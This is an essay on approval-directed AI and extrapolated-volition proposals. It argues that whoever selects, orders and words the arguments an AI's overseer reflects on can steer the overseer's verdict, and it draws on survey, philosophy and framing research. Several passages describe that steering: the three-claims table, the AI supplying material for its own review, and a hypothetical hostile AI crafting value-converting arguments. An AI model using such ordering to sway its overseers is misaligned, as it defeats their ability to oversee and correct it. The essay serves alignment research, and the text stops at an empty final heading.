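# Choosing and Ordering the Arguments an AI's Overseer Reflects On

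## Why someone must choose what the overseer hears

An approval-directed AI is a proposed kind of AI that chooses its actions by predicting which ones its overseer, the person or group whose judgement it should follow, would rate most highly. Some proposals use the overseer's reflective verdict instead of their first reaction. This is the judgement they would reach after thinking at length, with better information and more arguments than people usually have. The overseer needs arguments to think about, so someone has to choose which ones they hear, in what order and in what words.

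An American survey from 1948 shows how much order can matter. Interviewers asked one group whether the United States should let Communist reporters come in and send home the news as they saw it, and 37 per cent agreed. They first asked another group whether a Communist country such as Russia should admit American reporters, and 73 per cent of that group then agreed to admit Communist ones. Support for admitting American reporters was 90 per cent when that question came first and 66 per cent when it came second.

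Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley published the result in 1950, and retellings often mistakenly date the survey itself to that year. Two examples are *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* (2014) and a retelling by Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher who based an argument about human values on these figures. Both also give the lowest figure as 36 per cent. *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) gives the survey's correct date.

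The usual explanation is a norm of evenhandedness. Respondents who were asked the Communist question first answered from a dislike of Communist countries. Those who had just said that Russia should admit Americans noticed that it was only fair to do the same in return. Stark and colleagues explain that this happens only if respondents accept the norm, favour one party over the other, and don't think of the norm until the second question prompts them. The last condition is the most relevant to an AI's overseer, because it means the effect depends on when a consideration comes to mind. Someone who thought of reciprocity unprompted should give the same answer in either order. More schooling gave no protection in their surveys, though it might be expected to help people think of reciprocity unprompted.

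Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the reporters experiment in 1980 and found a smaller effect. Smith cross-tabulated their answers in *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*. His counts imply that about 57 per cent would admit Communist reporters when that question came first and about 76 per cent when it came second, a gap of 19 points, down from 36 in the earlier experiment. (Two column headings in his table look transposed, so these figures follow his text.) Between 2013 and 2015, Stark and colleagues tested a similar pair of questions, on whether businesses and labour unions may give money to political campaigns. In 1947, support for business contributions had been ten points higher when the union question came first. Stark and colleagues found a difference of four to six points in the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and Britain.

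Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, noted that many experiments had found no order effects, even between closely related questions. They also pointed out that an opinion question, unlike a question of fact such as someone's hourly pay, has no true value that a researcher could in principle look up elsewhere. Asking it in two orders can therefore show that answers shift, but usually not which order is better.

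### Arthur and Hugh

Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend (AI alignment), explains approval-directed agents with two characters, an AI named Arthur and an overseer named Hugh. For each available action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. In the simplest version, from Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, Hugh understands the situation, has a few hours to think, and rates the action from 0 to 1.

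Arthur's choice depends on how Hugh uses the rating scale. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and believes Hugh would know for certain whether it will. If Hugh gave 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving would have an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting 0.01, so Arthur would drive. Christiano proposes that Hugh punish a disastrous crossing heavily and needless caution only a little. If Hugh always rated waiting 0.995, for example, it would beat the 0.99 for driving. Hugh can do this more easily if he knows which possibilities Arthur was weighing, and someone has to tell him.

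Hugh might approve a contract at a glance but reject it after spending an afternoon on its clauses. Christiano's rule uses the second, reflective verdict, whereas a thumbs-up button records immediate approval. The reflective verdict is hypothetical. Arthur may make billions of small decisions a second, and much of the scheme's appeal is that Arthur can predict what Hugh would have said without Hugh being present. Because the real Hugh doesn't have to do the thinking, the imagined Hugh can consider each decision for far longer than would be practical. He can also have powerful computers, the benefit of hindsight and many assistants.

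Those assistants will bring him arguments. Christiano suggests that Arthur could also advise Hugh on how to be a better overseer, in which case the AI under review would supply material for its own review.

Christiano also worries that a Hugh who thinks for a very long time might come to care less about the real world, or become convinced that he is living in a simulation. A few hours at his desk under normal conditions would keep him closer to his ordinary values and make his answer easier to predict. Keeping the reflection short seems sensible, but the shorter it is, the fewer arguments Hugh can hear and the more his answer depends on each one.

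### "All the arguments"

In a more ambitious proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) suggested that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", so far as those wishes agree. The summary in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* includes the condition that people could "consider all the arguments", so the proposal seems at first not to require anyone to choose among them.

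The phrase is harmless for some questions. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. He needs only that fact to correct his choice, and it hardly matters when he learns it or how anyone words it.

Moral questions are rarely settled neatly, and a person's answer can depend on which arguments they hear. Arbital gives the example of someone bent on revenge against the Capulet family, who might give it up after a long talk about how revenge affects civilisations in the long run. Whoever gives that talk has chosen those arguments. Someone else could spend the same time arguing for revenge on grounds of honour, deterrence and loyalty to the dead.

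No finite reasoner could hear everything that bears on such a question, because any argument can prompt a reply, and that reply another. Even with a fixed list, someone would have to choose from it. If Hugh has four hours and each argument takes ten minutes, he hears 24. There are about 8 × 10²² ways to pick 24 arguments from a list of only 100, and about 6 × 10²³ ways to order each selection. A much faster mind might get through the whole list, but it would still hear the arguments in one order and in particular words. An ideal calculator of probabilities could perhaps reach the same conclusion from the same evidence in any order, but that conclusion would be the calculator's, and the purpose is to consult Hugh.

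Further down, the Arbital page makes the weaker claim that the improved person can "consider more possible arguments" and assess their validity. A finite reasoner can do that, but "more" doesn't specify which arguments to consider.

Yudkowsky anticipated part of the difficulty. He used the word "spread" for cases where the extrapolation could come out in several ways, or where nobody could predict how it would come out. When spread and self-contradiction grow too large, his AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess. This would guard against order effects if the procedure tries several orders. If a designer fixes one sequence in advance, the prediction may come out the same every time and show no spread, even if another order would have led to a very different verdict. Yudkowsky also allowed the extrapolation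 to leave out some social influences, and gave the most appealing trash-talk television show as an example. Even this omission is a decision about what people hear before reaching a verdict.

Wording raises the same problem. In another of Arbital's examples, a person prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One way to help would be to work out what they would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular. But their answer might vary wildly with how someone explained this to them. In that case, Arbital suggests falling back on something simpler, such as the topping they would pick if they had to choose among all three at once.

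Christiano's rule therefore has hidden inputs. If R(*a*) is the rating Hugh would give action *a*, that rating may also depend on the set of considerations *S* that he hears, their order *o* and their wording *w*, so Arthur has to predict R(*a*; *S*, *o*, *w*). Arthur cannot look for the best action until someone has fixed *S*, *o* and *w*. The reflection procedure consists of the rules that fix these three inputs, along with the steps and the stopping point. The selector is whoever or whatever picks *S* from the pool of candidate arguments and puts it in order.

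### From contingent answers to manipulable values

In the reporters survey, some people's answers depended on which question came first. Armstrong argues that neither answer was their real one, because their values on the matter were underdetermined. A few respondents presumably had firm commitments to press freedom or to national security, but he thinks most held soft versions of both, and the opening question made one of them more prominent. If contingent facts decide what people value, he argues, an agent with enough power and intelligence can manipulate their values by manipulating those facts. But excluding contingent facts from the process would leave the values underdetermined, and an AI instructed to satisfy them could not determine what to do.

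The first step applies to at least 36 in every hundred people, since 37 per cent said yes in one order and 73 per cent in the other. The true share could be higher, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out in a total. Smith found such cancelling in another experiment, which asked about alienation and about confidence in major companies. When the alienation questions came first, the share with a great deal of confidence was 23 points lower in the middle of the alienation scale and nearly 12 points higher among the least alienated, though these groups were small. Smith suspected that the middle group contained many people with weak attitudes, much as Armstrong expects people to be most changeable where they have thought least. Smith's checks gave this little support. The middle group did not contain more non-voters than the sample as a whole, although the corresponding group in an experiment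 on taxes and spending did (33 per cent against 22).

The survey also differs from a reflection because respondents who got the Communist question first answered it before hearing the other one. The contrast between 37 and 73 per cent therefore partly compares people who had one question in mind with people who had two. By the end both groups had heard both questions and their answers still differed, but nobody had invited them to go back and revise. If Hugh could review everything before his final rating, the order might matter less, though the survey doesn't show how much less.

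Armstrong's second step holds despite these doubts, because it works with a weaker assumption than the one he makes. Even if Hugh has a true value on some question and a bad order of arguments only hides it, a selector who knows which order hides it can still change the verdict. This is steering, which means changing the outcome by choosing what the overseer hears, when, and in what words. Steering doesn't require false statements, and the interviewers in 1948 lied to nobody.

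Christiano has a partial answer. In his version where Arthur learns from examples of Hugh's ratings, Arthur takes the action it expects Hugh to rate highly and doesn't try to manipulate the rating. Christiano also expects mistakes in an approval-directed system to be mild. If Hugh rated actions apathetically, Arthur would behave lackadaisically, and people would quickly notice. A skewed choice of arguments looks like a harder case. It could leave Hugh alert, sincere and confident in his verdict, while nothing in Arthur's behaviour revealed the problem. A designer could also cause it through carelessness, without anyone trying to manipulate Hugh. People disagree about how far the choice of arguments can determine a verdict. One objection to reflective proposals is that a suitable order of arguments could lead people to almost any conclusion. AI debate, in which two systems argue opposite answers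 before a judge, would at least give each system a reason to supply what the other left out.

### Evidence in place of a trial run

Nobody has run a full reflection procedure of this kind and given its verdict to an AI, so the evidence has to come from related areas: philosophical work on idealised judgement, formal models of how opinions change, experiments on order and wording, debate experiments with human and AI judges, and the practice of courts and citizens' assemblies. All of these differ from Hugh's case in some way. Survey respondents answer in seconds, with nothing at stake. Jurors may listen for weeks, but they mostly decide what happened, whereas Hugh has to say how good an action is.

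Experiments on people also cannot test the same fresh person with two orders, because nobody can unhear an argument, so researchers have to compare groups instead. A language model can start afresh each time. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) describes a test in which Google's Gemini answered a media questionnaire as 1,144 simulated Koreans, three times with the items in a fixed order and also with them in random order. The fixed-order runs differed by at most 2.8 percentage points on the relevant items. Random order moved four of five items, including subscriptions and the use of generative AI, by more than that, and changes of wording also affected the answers. Arthur would have to predict Hugh in a similar way, and the prediction could have its own order effects, which might not match those of the real Hugh.

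## Deciding whether order-dependence is a fault

If Hugh's verdict changes with the order of the arguments, a selector can exploit this by choosing the order. That makes order-dependence dangerous, but it doesn't show that Hugh reasons badly. A student who reads a proof before the definitions it uses will judge it differently from one who read the definitions first, and few teachers would call that bad reasoning. We can start with a kind of reasoning whose result provably doesn't depend on order.

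### Evidence that commutes

A Bayesian reasoner holds beliefs as probabilities and revises them by a fixed rule, which is easiest to follow in odds. For each piece of evidence, the reasoner multiplies the current odds of a claim by the Bayes factor, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

Suppose Hugh is 50 per cent confident that a bridge is safe, or odds of 1:1. An engineer's report favours safety by 3:1, and a photograph of a crack favours danger by 3:1. If he reads the report first, his odds rise to 3:1 (75 per cent) and the photograph brings them back to 1:1. If he sees the photograph first, his odds fall to 1:3 (25 per cent) and the report brings them back to 1:1. He finishes at 50 per cent either way because the report multiplies his odds by 3, the photograph multiplies them by ⅓, and multiplication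 is commutative, meaning that the order doesn't change the result.

The guarantee covers only Hugh's final opinion. If he ran out of time after one item, he would be at 75 or 25 per cent depending on which came first. The influence of a single item can also depend on its position. If two newspapers reprint the same agency story, whichever Hugh reads first changes his opinion and the other adds nothing, but his final opinion is the same in either order. A researcher who asked for his opinion after every item would find order effects even though Hugh had made no mistake.

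The argument for requiring commutativity is that the same total information should lead to the same final opinions. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, imagine someone who reads two newspaper columns about two election races. This reader's final opinions shouldn't depend on which column came first. By the same reasoning, if two copies of Hugh hear the same arguments and still disagree at the end, at least one of them has responded to something other than the arguments.

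### When updating does not commute

Bayes' rule in its simplest form requires the reasoner to become certain of the evidence. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey pointed out that experience is often vaguer than that. A look at a piece of cloth by candlelight may leave someone more confident that it is green without making them certain of anything. Jeffrey's rule lets the experience set a new probability *x* for the claim *E* (the cloth is green) and then adjusts every other belief *H* to match:

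P′(*H*) = P(*H* | *E*) · *x* + P(*H* | not-*E*) · (1 − *x*)

This rule can fail to commute. Suppose Hugh's confidence starts at 50 per cent, one look sets it at 80 per cent, and another sets it at 30. He ends at 30 per cent in that order and at 80 per cent in the reverse order, because the later look replaces the confidence set by the earlier one. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) gives an example of this and notes that methods which assign a likelihood to each piece of uncertain evidence do commute.

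Some philosophers saw this as a defect in Jeffrey's rule. Lange (2000), in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?*, replied that the two sequences don't contain the same experiences in a different order. Hugh must learn more from a look that lowers his probability from 80 per cent to 30 than from one that lowers it from 50 to 30. Wagner (2002), in *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity*, used Bayes factors to make the same point. Two people learn the same thing when their odds change by the same factor, even if they finish with different probabilities.

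In the cloth example, going from 50 to 80 per cent multiplies Hugh's odds by 4. Going from 80 to 30 multiplies them by 3/28, or about 0.11, whereas going from 50 to 30 multiplies them by 3/7, or about 0.43. To take the original evidence in reverse order, Hugh would have to apply the factor of 3/28 first, which takes him to about 10 per cent, and then the factor of 4, which takes him to 30 per cent, the same as before.

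In 1978 Hartry Field found a version of Jeffrey's rule in which the order of experiences doesn't matter. Each experience has a number β for how strongly it supports *E*. The reasoner multiplies the odds on *E* by β, then uses Jeffrey's formula to update their other beliefs. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that the same arithmetic works for other people's opinions. If a reader is 40 per cent confident that a candidate will win and an equally well-informed columnist is 80 per cent confident, splitting the difference gives 60 per cent. Multiplying the odds (2:3 by 4:1), a rule they call "upco", gives 8:3, or about 73 per cent.

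They also prove that, among rules that meet four conditions, only upco guarantees the same result in either order. When the other person is at 50 per cent, the result must rise with the reader's own starting confidence. Two people who are both at 50 per cent must stay there, small changes in opinion must not cause jumps in the result, and swapping the two opinions must make no difference. The last condition restricts the theorem to advisers who are as competent and well informed as the reader.

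Their worked example shows that averaging opinions can break commutativity even when nobody misleads the reader. The reader gives candidate X a 40 per cent chance and candidate Y, in another race, a 50 per cent chance, with a 30 per cent chance that both win. One columnist puts X at 80 per cent and another puts Y at 60. With upco, the reader finishes at about 76 per cent for X and 72 per cent for Y in either order. If the reader instead averages their own probability with each columnist's, Y finishes at about 59 per cent when the column on X comes first and about 63 per cent when it comes second.

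A rule that gives the same result in any order can still go wrong. Daniel Garber objected that, under Field's proposal, a second glance at the same cloth in the same light would multiply the odds by β again, even though it teaches almost nothing. With a factor of 3, three glances would take Hugh from 50 per cent to 75, 90 and then 96. *Comments on Carl Wagner's Jeffrey Conditioning and External Bayesianity* (Petersen 2008) describes Wagner's "uniformity rule", which extends the idea of equal factors to comparisons between people. Under either rule, Hugh still has to notice when he has heard something before. If he doesn't, a selector could steer him by repeating arguments without changing their order.

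Sometimes the later item should replace the earlier one. If a second message corrects a misprint in the first, Hugh should drop the first figure. He should also drop his first adviser's opinion if the second has read everything the first read and more. Order can also change what a person hears. In Pettigrew and Weisberg's example, a pundit offers a serious opinion if interviewed first, but is so insulted by coming second that they adopt wild views.

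If each assistant told Hugh what his confidence should now be, and he obeyed, the last one to speak would always set the final figure. The assistants could avoid some of this accidental overwriting by telling him how strongly a consideration counts and letting him decide the figure himself.

All-or-nothing beliefs, which include many of people's moral views, have a similar problem. According to *Order effects in dynamic semantics* (2013), the order in which statements are accepted doesn't matter in the classical account, but order generally does matter when beliefs are revised in light of new evidence. Someone who believes that the moon consists of blue cheese, and then learns that it is rock, has to give up one of those beliefs. They keep the later one if new information always takes priority, and the earlier one if established beliefs always do.

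### Three claims and six orders

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a man called Giovanni who holds three moral views, based on a well-known argument of Peter Singer's about giving to charity:

- The drowning claim: it is wrong to let a child drown in order to save an expensive suit.
- The shopping claim: it is permissible to buy the suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child.
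- The parity claim: there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases.

Any two of these claims are consistent, but all three are not. If the drowning and parity claims are true, buying the suit is wrong. If the shopping and parity claims are true, letting the child drown is permissible. If the drowning and shopping claims are true, the two cases must differ in some way that matters.

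Suppose Hugh shares these views and reflects by accepting each claim in turn unless it contradicts what he has already accepted. He will then always reject whichever claim comes last.

| Order in which Hugh hears the claims | Claim he rejects | What he concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Drowning, shopping, parity | Parity | The cases differ morally |
| Shopping, drowning, parity | Parity | The cases differ morally |
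| Drowning, parity, shopping | Shopping | Buying the suit is wrong |
| Parity, drowning, shopping | Shopping | Buying the suit is wrong |
| Shopping, parity, drowning | Drowning | Letting the child drown is permissible |
| Parity, shopping, drowning | Drowning | Letting the child drown is permissible |

The selector therefore decides which claim Hugh rejects by putting it last. A selector who wants Hugh to approve of donations puts the shopping claim last, and one who sells suits puts the parity claim last. Hugh hears all three claims in either case, and nobody tells him anything false. If Hugh instead let each new claim displace an old one, the last claim would always survive, so a selector also needs to know which rule Hugh follows.

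Taking a majority vote across the six orders doesn't solve the problem. Four of them leave Hugh thinking that he may buy the suit, but two of those four also leave him thinking that he may let a child drown. The vote depends on how many ways of resolving the contradiction permit the purchase, not on how much Hugh cares about each claim.

A reasoner who weighs the claims together can do better. Suppose Hugh is 95 per cent confident of the drowning claim, 80 per cent of the shopping claim and 60 per cent of the parity claim, and at first treats them as independent. He then notices that they can't all be true. Ruling out that combination and rescaling the rest leaves him at about 91 per cent for the drowning claim, 63 per cent for the shopping claim and 26 per cent for the parity claim. His confidence falls most in the claim he was least sure of, wherever it came in the sequence. Carlsmith stipulates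 that Giovanni, too, would give up the parity claim if he had to give one up. For him the order-dependence would be a plain fault, caused by treating the claims he accepted early as settled.

This remedy requires Hugh to have a stable view of how much each claim matters to him. If the arguments he hears first also change that view, the order matters again.

### List's model and overseers who are groups

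Christian List's *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (2004) describes a person or group that decides logically connected propositions one at a time, with earlier decisions constraining later ones. The process is path-dependent if the outcome changes with the order. List proved that certain failures of rationality in the agent's initial views are necessary and sufficient for this. Hugh has such a failure, because he is disposed to accept three claims that contradict one another. If his initial views had been consistent and had settled every proposition, every order would have confirmed them.

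List also showed that even groups of rational members can't always avoid path dependence. Suppose the overseer is a committee of three. Anna accepts the drowning and shopping claims and rejects parity. Ben accepts drowning and parity and rejects shopping. Chloe accepts shopping and parity and rejects drowning. Each member is consistent, but every claim has a two-to-one majority. If the committee votes on the claims in turn and holds itself to its earlier decisions, it must reject whichever claim comes last, even though two members support it.

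Whoever sets such a committee's agenda can therefore choose the result. List's third finding was that path dependence exposes decisions to this kind of agenda-setting and to strategic voting. Replacing Hugh with a panel of careful people would not remove the problem, and could create it even if no individual member had it.

### What full information leaves open

Carlsmith doubts that Hugh would reach the same conclusions regardless of order, even if he eventually heard every argument. He discusses the view that what is valuable for a person depends on what an idealised version of them would value, someone with full information who had thought everything through. Carlsmith thinks that even if this idealised person eventually learned every fact, read every novel and had every relevant experience, they might end up with very different values depending on the order.

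Hugh's final belief about the bridge can be checked against the bridge itself. On the view Carlsmith is examining, values can't be checked this way, because the idealised person's attitudes are supposed to make things valuable. If two equally well-informed versions of Hugh disagree about values, no further fact shows which of them took the wrong route.

Carlsmith also gives a reason to expect the disagreements to persist even with full information. Many people who hold this view believe, following David Hume, that no one can work out from facts alone, even a complete set of them, what to want for its own sake. If they are right, Giovanni could learn the price of the suit, the charity's record and the name of the distant child, and still have to decide which of his three claims to give up.

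Letting the person choose their own method of reflection may only move the problem to that choice. Carlsmith imagines someone called Bob whose choice of method depends on the weather, his breakfast, and which books he has read and in what order. If Bob were asked which of these situations best represents his real plan for working out his values, his answer might also vary with the weather and the books.

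Carlsmith presents this as a possibility, and nobody has two fully informed people to compare. In ordinary life, people's values do depend on the order of their experiences, as when a new partner's interests shape what someone reads and whom they meet. But people in ordinary life never hear all the other arguments, so we can learn little from them about someone who eventually would. Carlsmith also allows that different routes might converge, or at least share a pattern. He thinks it unlikely that many idealised versions of himself would want to maximise helium or eat as many bricks as possible. Giovanni's possible outcomes are similarly limited, since each keeps two of the three views he started with.

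### Could the right order lead anywhere?

A stronger worry goes back to the comments on a 2008 blog post by Yudkowsky, now on LessWrong. Yudkowsky had suggested treating our present values as an approximation to the morality we would have if we heard all the arguments, so far as that extrapolation was coherent. A commenter named Marcello replied that there could be "nasty butterfly effects", because the order of the arguments, or a person's mood on hearing them, might influence which ones they came to trust. He asked what should happen if a moral reasoner who considered everything could reach more than one final view, or never reached one.

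Later discussions often greatly overstate Marcello's objection as the claim that a suitable order could convince people of almost anything. Order alone probably can't do that. In the three-claims example, the selector chooses among three outcomes, all of which Hugh's starting views made available. To bring him to a conclusion with no support in those views, the selector would also need to supply new arguments, which requires some control of the pool.

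Wei Dai, another contributor, described a selector with that control. He imagined a hostile superintelligent AI that crafts an argument to convert someone to a particular morality and make them ignore all later arguments, and asked whether it could do the same to another person with a different morality. He also said that even if most orders led to the same conclusion, that might be an accident, because human minds did not develop to hear every possible moral argument. He asked whether Yudkowsky would accept a conclusion in support of voluntary human extinction if most orders led to it.

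In reply, one commenter hypothesized that the objection would no longer apply once people knew about order effects. Most people, the commenter suggested, don't like having values that depend on the order in which they heard the arguments, so they would keep reflecting until each reached a stable set of values.

It works for Giovanni because, once someone shows him that his answer depends on the order, he can say which claim he would give up. Someone who can't say which could also reach a stable view, but that view might differ with the order. Each of the three outcomes in the table is consistent, so whichever one Hugh reached, he would have no contradiction left to prompt more thought. People may also misjudge how stable their views are. When the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested professional philosophers on moral dilemmas, those who reported having a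 stable opinion beforehand were no less subject to order effects than the others.

Yudkowsky replied that an AI should act only where the extrapolated values cohere, which fits his earlier advice on spread. Wei Dai answered that anyone who expects little coherence should either build something else or plan for an AI that stops without giving an answer.

Another contributor, orthonormal, was willing to accept several possible answers. Orthonormal imagined a class of reflection procedures, such as a thousand copies of Paul Christiano discussing what an AI should do until a large majority agrees. Small differences between the procedures might lead to different futures, but orthonormal would consider a genuinely random draw from the class a pretty good outcome.

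If Hugh's three claims came in random order, each outcome would have a one-in-three chance and nobody could steer him by choosing the order. But a random order would sometimes produce a Hugh who thinks he may let the child drown, and the real Hugh would probably want to rule that out beforehand. Random ordering is much more acceptable when every possible outcome is tolerable.

### An argument that proves too much

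Experimental philosophers have used order effects to argue that intuitive judgements about thought experiments are unreliable. They say philosophers shouldn't build theories on judgements that change depending on which of two stories comes first. The same argument would apply to Hugh's verdicts.

Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, reply that the argument from order-sensitivity to unreliability conflates two kinds of effect. Updating effects appear in answers people give before they have seen all the material, and genuine ordering effects appear in answers they give afterwards. Researchers have good evidence of updating effects, but these don't show that anyone is unreliable, because people may have learned something from the first story that bears on the second. The evidence for genuine ordering effects is weak. If order-sensitive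 judgements were unreliable, deliberation, testimony, memory and perception would be unreliable too, since all of these are sensitive to order in the relevant sense.

Order can also be part of the evidence. A smile followed by a frown on the same face means something different from a frown followed by a smile. Someone who responded to both the same way would be missing information.

The 1948 reporters survey mostly shows an updating effect in this sense, because people who thought of reciprocity after the first question had a relevant reason to answer the second differently.

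Schwitzgebel agrees that it would be silly to reject every source of knowledge that shows some order effect, but he thinks the damage depends on how large and common the effects are. In his experiments with Cushman, order shifted opinion by roughly 10 to 20 per cent on several kinds of moral dilemma. He also doubts that reading a pair of short, familiar stories taught professional philosophers anything that would justify changing their minds.

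His best evidence comes from a question that the philosophers answered after reading both stories. In one story, a woman pushes a man in front of a runaway boxcar to save five people. In the other, a woman diverts the boxcar with a switch, killing one person. The question was about the doctrine of double effect, which many people take to imply that pushing is worse. Philosophers who had read the switch story first endorsed the doctrine more often. Both groups had read the same material by then, so this is a genuine ordering effect by Horne and Livengood's own definition.

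Horne and Livengood doubt that such effects last, and think passing ones are unlikely to matter to philosophy outside the laboratory. Schwitzgebel agrees that one questionnaire won't change a philosopher permanently, but he worries that opinions which move one way today may move the other way tomorrow. The short duration of an effect is even less reassuring with an AI's overseer. A philosopher can reconsider before publishing, but Arthur may act on the predicted rating straight away, so an effect that would have worn off by the evening could still decide whether he drives across the bridge.

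### Order that teaches and order that tips

Order is informative when an earlier item gives Hugh something he needs to understand or weigh a later one, as definitions do for a student following a proof, or when the sequence itself carries information, as with the smile and the frown. Order merely sways his verdict when he has understood every item equally well in both sequences and still reaches different verdicts. This is the case when Hugh rejects whichever of the three claims comes last, because he knows the same claims at the end of all six orders.

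A designer can test for the difference by giving copies of Hugh the same material in different orders, then letting each review all of it before giving a final rating. If the order affected what they learned, the gap between their ratings should shrink, because a copy who read the proof before the definitions can now reread it knowing them. If a gap remains, each copy can try to explain it to the other. One may point to a premise or fact that the other overlooked, in which case there is still something to teach. If neither can, and one simply considered the parity claim settled before reading the shopping claim, the order has tipped their ratings.

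People will dispute some cases. A defender of Singer's argument might insist that the drowning child should come first, because that case reveals a principle people already hold but tend to forget when they shop. A critic could reply that starting with the suit shows just as clearly how narrow the principle is. Both might be right that their preferred order makes something easier to notice. But once Hugh has noticed both points, he has nothing more to learn from the order, and any effect it still has on his judgement can't count in favour of either side.

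The selector should treat the two kinds of effect differently. When earlier items help Hugh understand later ones, some sequences are better than others, and the selector should use a good one, as a textbook author would. The selector can defend the choice by naming what the later item depends on. When the order only sways Hugh toward one conclusion, the selector has no such defence, and using a single fixed sequence would present the selector's choice as Hugh's verdict. Hugh's view of which claim he would give up may settle the matter. If he has none, the procedure should report that the question is open.

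Going back over the material works less well if Hugh has already committed himself to a judgment. Schwitzgebel thinks this happened to the philosophers, whose support for the principle seemed to shift to justify the ratings they had just given. A designer could reduce the risk by asking Hugh for ratings only after he has heard everything.

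## Estimating how far order and wording move careful people

How much power a selector has over Hugh depends on how strongly he responds to order and wording. Hugh should be well informed and unhurried, so professional philosophers judging moral puzzles they already know are a better guide to this than survey respondents who answer in seconds. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, gave such puzzles to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects, whom they reached through university departments. Nearly all the philosophers had doctorates, and about a fifth were professors specialising in ethics.

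### The boxcar stories

Everyone read two versions of the runaway boxcar story, in random order. One was Switch, where diverting the boxcar kills one person instead of five. The other was Push for half of the participants and Drop for the rest. In Drop, someone pulls a lever to drop a person into the boxcar's path instead of pushing them. After each version, participants rated the action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral.

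The experimenters also asked half of the participants to reflect by weighing arguments on both sides and considering how they would respond if the story were varied or described differently. These participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering, and could then take as long as they liked. They spent a median of 98 seconds on the first story, compared with 49 seconds for the other participants.

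Order mostly affected Switch. Its average rating was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, so people thought the same act slightly good in one order and slightly bad in the other. Push moved much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. People who had just condemned the push seem to have judged the switch by the same standard, while approving of the switch first made people only slightly more lenient about the push. As a result, respondents gave Push and Switch the same rating more often when Switch came second (45 per cent) than when it came first (24 per cent). For Drop and Switch, the figures were 70 and 46 per cent.

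One point is a sixth of this scale's range, equivalent to about 0.17 on Hugh's scale from 0 to 1. That is far more than the 0.005 by which waiting beat driving in the bridge example. But a shift only matters to Arthur if it changes which action has the highest rating. Order narrowed the gap between Push and Switch from about 2 points to roughly 1.3, and only 2 per cent of participants rated Switch as worse than the story they read with it. An AI choosing between pushing and switching would therefore almost always have made the same choice. But if doing nothing counted as neutral, which story the overseer read first could have changed an AI's choice between switching and doing nothing.

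The philosophers shifted about as much as everyone else, and the sample was large enough that the experimenters would very probably have detected even a small difference. Their comparisons among philosophers are less precise. The share of ethics specialists who rated both stories alike rose from 26 per cent when Switch came first to 56 per cent when it came second, while the share among other philosophers rose from 42 to 52 per cent. This difference between the two groups was not statistically significant and was one of many the experimenters examined, so it is weak evidence that studying ethics makes people more suggestible. The experimenters found no sign that familiarity with the puzzles or claimed expertise on them made anyone steadier.

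Participants in the reflection group were less likely to rate the two stories alike (39 per cent, against 54 per cent in the other group), perhaps because they noticed more differences between the stories. But order shifted both groups' answers by a similar amount.

### "Saved" and "die"

The same participants then read about two disasters. In one, a disease threatens to kill 800 people and the reader must choose between two programmes. Programme A saves 200 people for certain. Programme B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody, so it also saves 200 on average. Some participants read this version, and others read a version that described the same programmes by how many people would die. The other disaster, a nuclear meltdown, had similar odds, and each participant read it in the wording they had not seen for the disease.

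In the first disaster scenario, 32 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble when the text described the outcomes as people saved, and 79 per cent did when it described them as deaths. Among the other participants, the figures were 43 and 83 per cent. These differences are about twice as large as the effect of order on the boxcar stories, and here the wording also changed which option the majority chose. Most of the philosophers said they already knew about framing effects, and the reflection group had instructions to consider other descriptions, but neither the knowledge nor the instructions made a detectable difference.

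Order mattered here too. People's answers about the second disaster moved towards those that others had given to the opposite wording, as if the first description had set an anchor.

The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that these responses may be rational, because the two descriptions may give people different information. If people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, Programme A might save more than that, which makes it the better choice. If they take "600 people will die" to mean at least 600, more than that might die under Programme A, which favours the gamble.

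Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording was the same whether a disaster came first or second, so Mandel's explanation predicts the same pattern in both positions. They would also expect a smaller effect among experts, who should know that the numbers were exact. Neither reply settles the matter. Someone who reads "200" as "at least 200" may also want to give two consistent answers, which would pull the second towards the first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman accept that some other reading might make the responses rational. For a designer, the cause matters mostly because the selector can fix ambiguity by writing "exactly 200", but more precise numbers won't help if people simply respond to the mention of death.

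Other research on expertise is slightly more mixed. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 1998 meta-analysis by Anton Kühberger, which found that the size of framing effects did not differ significantly between types of participant, and a 2014 study in which intelligence analysts showed larger framing effects than college students. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann (2021) tested expert ethicists and laypeople for five well-known biases in a large online study. The ethicists showed some of the biases but did slightly better than the laypeople on others. Expertise may therefore help a little with some biases, but a designer can't rely on it to protect Hugh.

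### General principles

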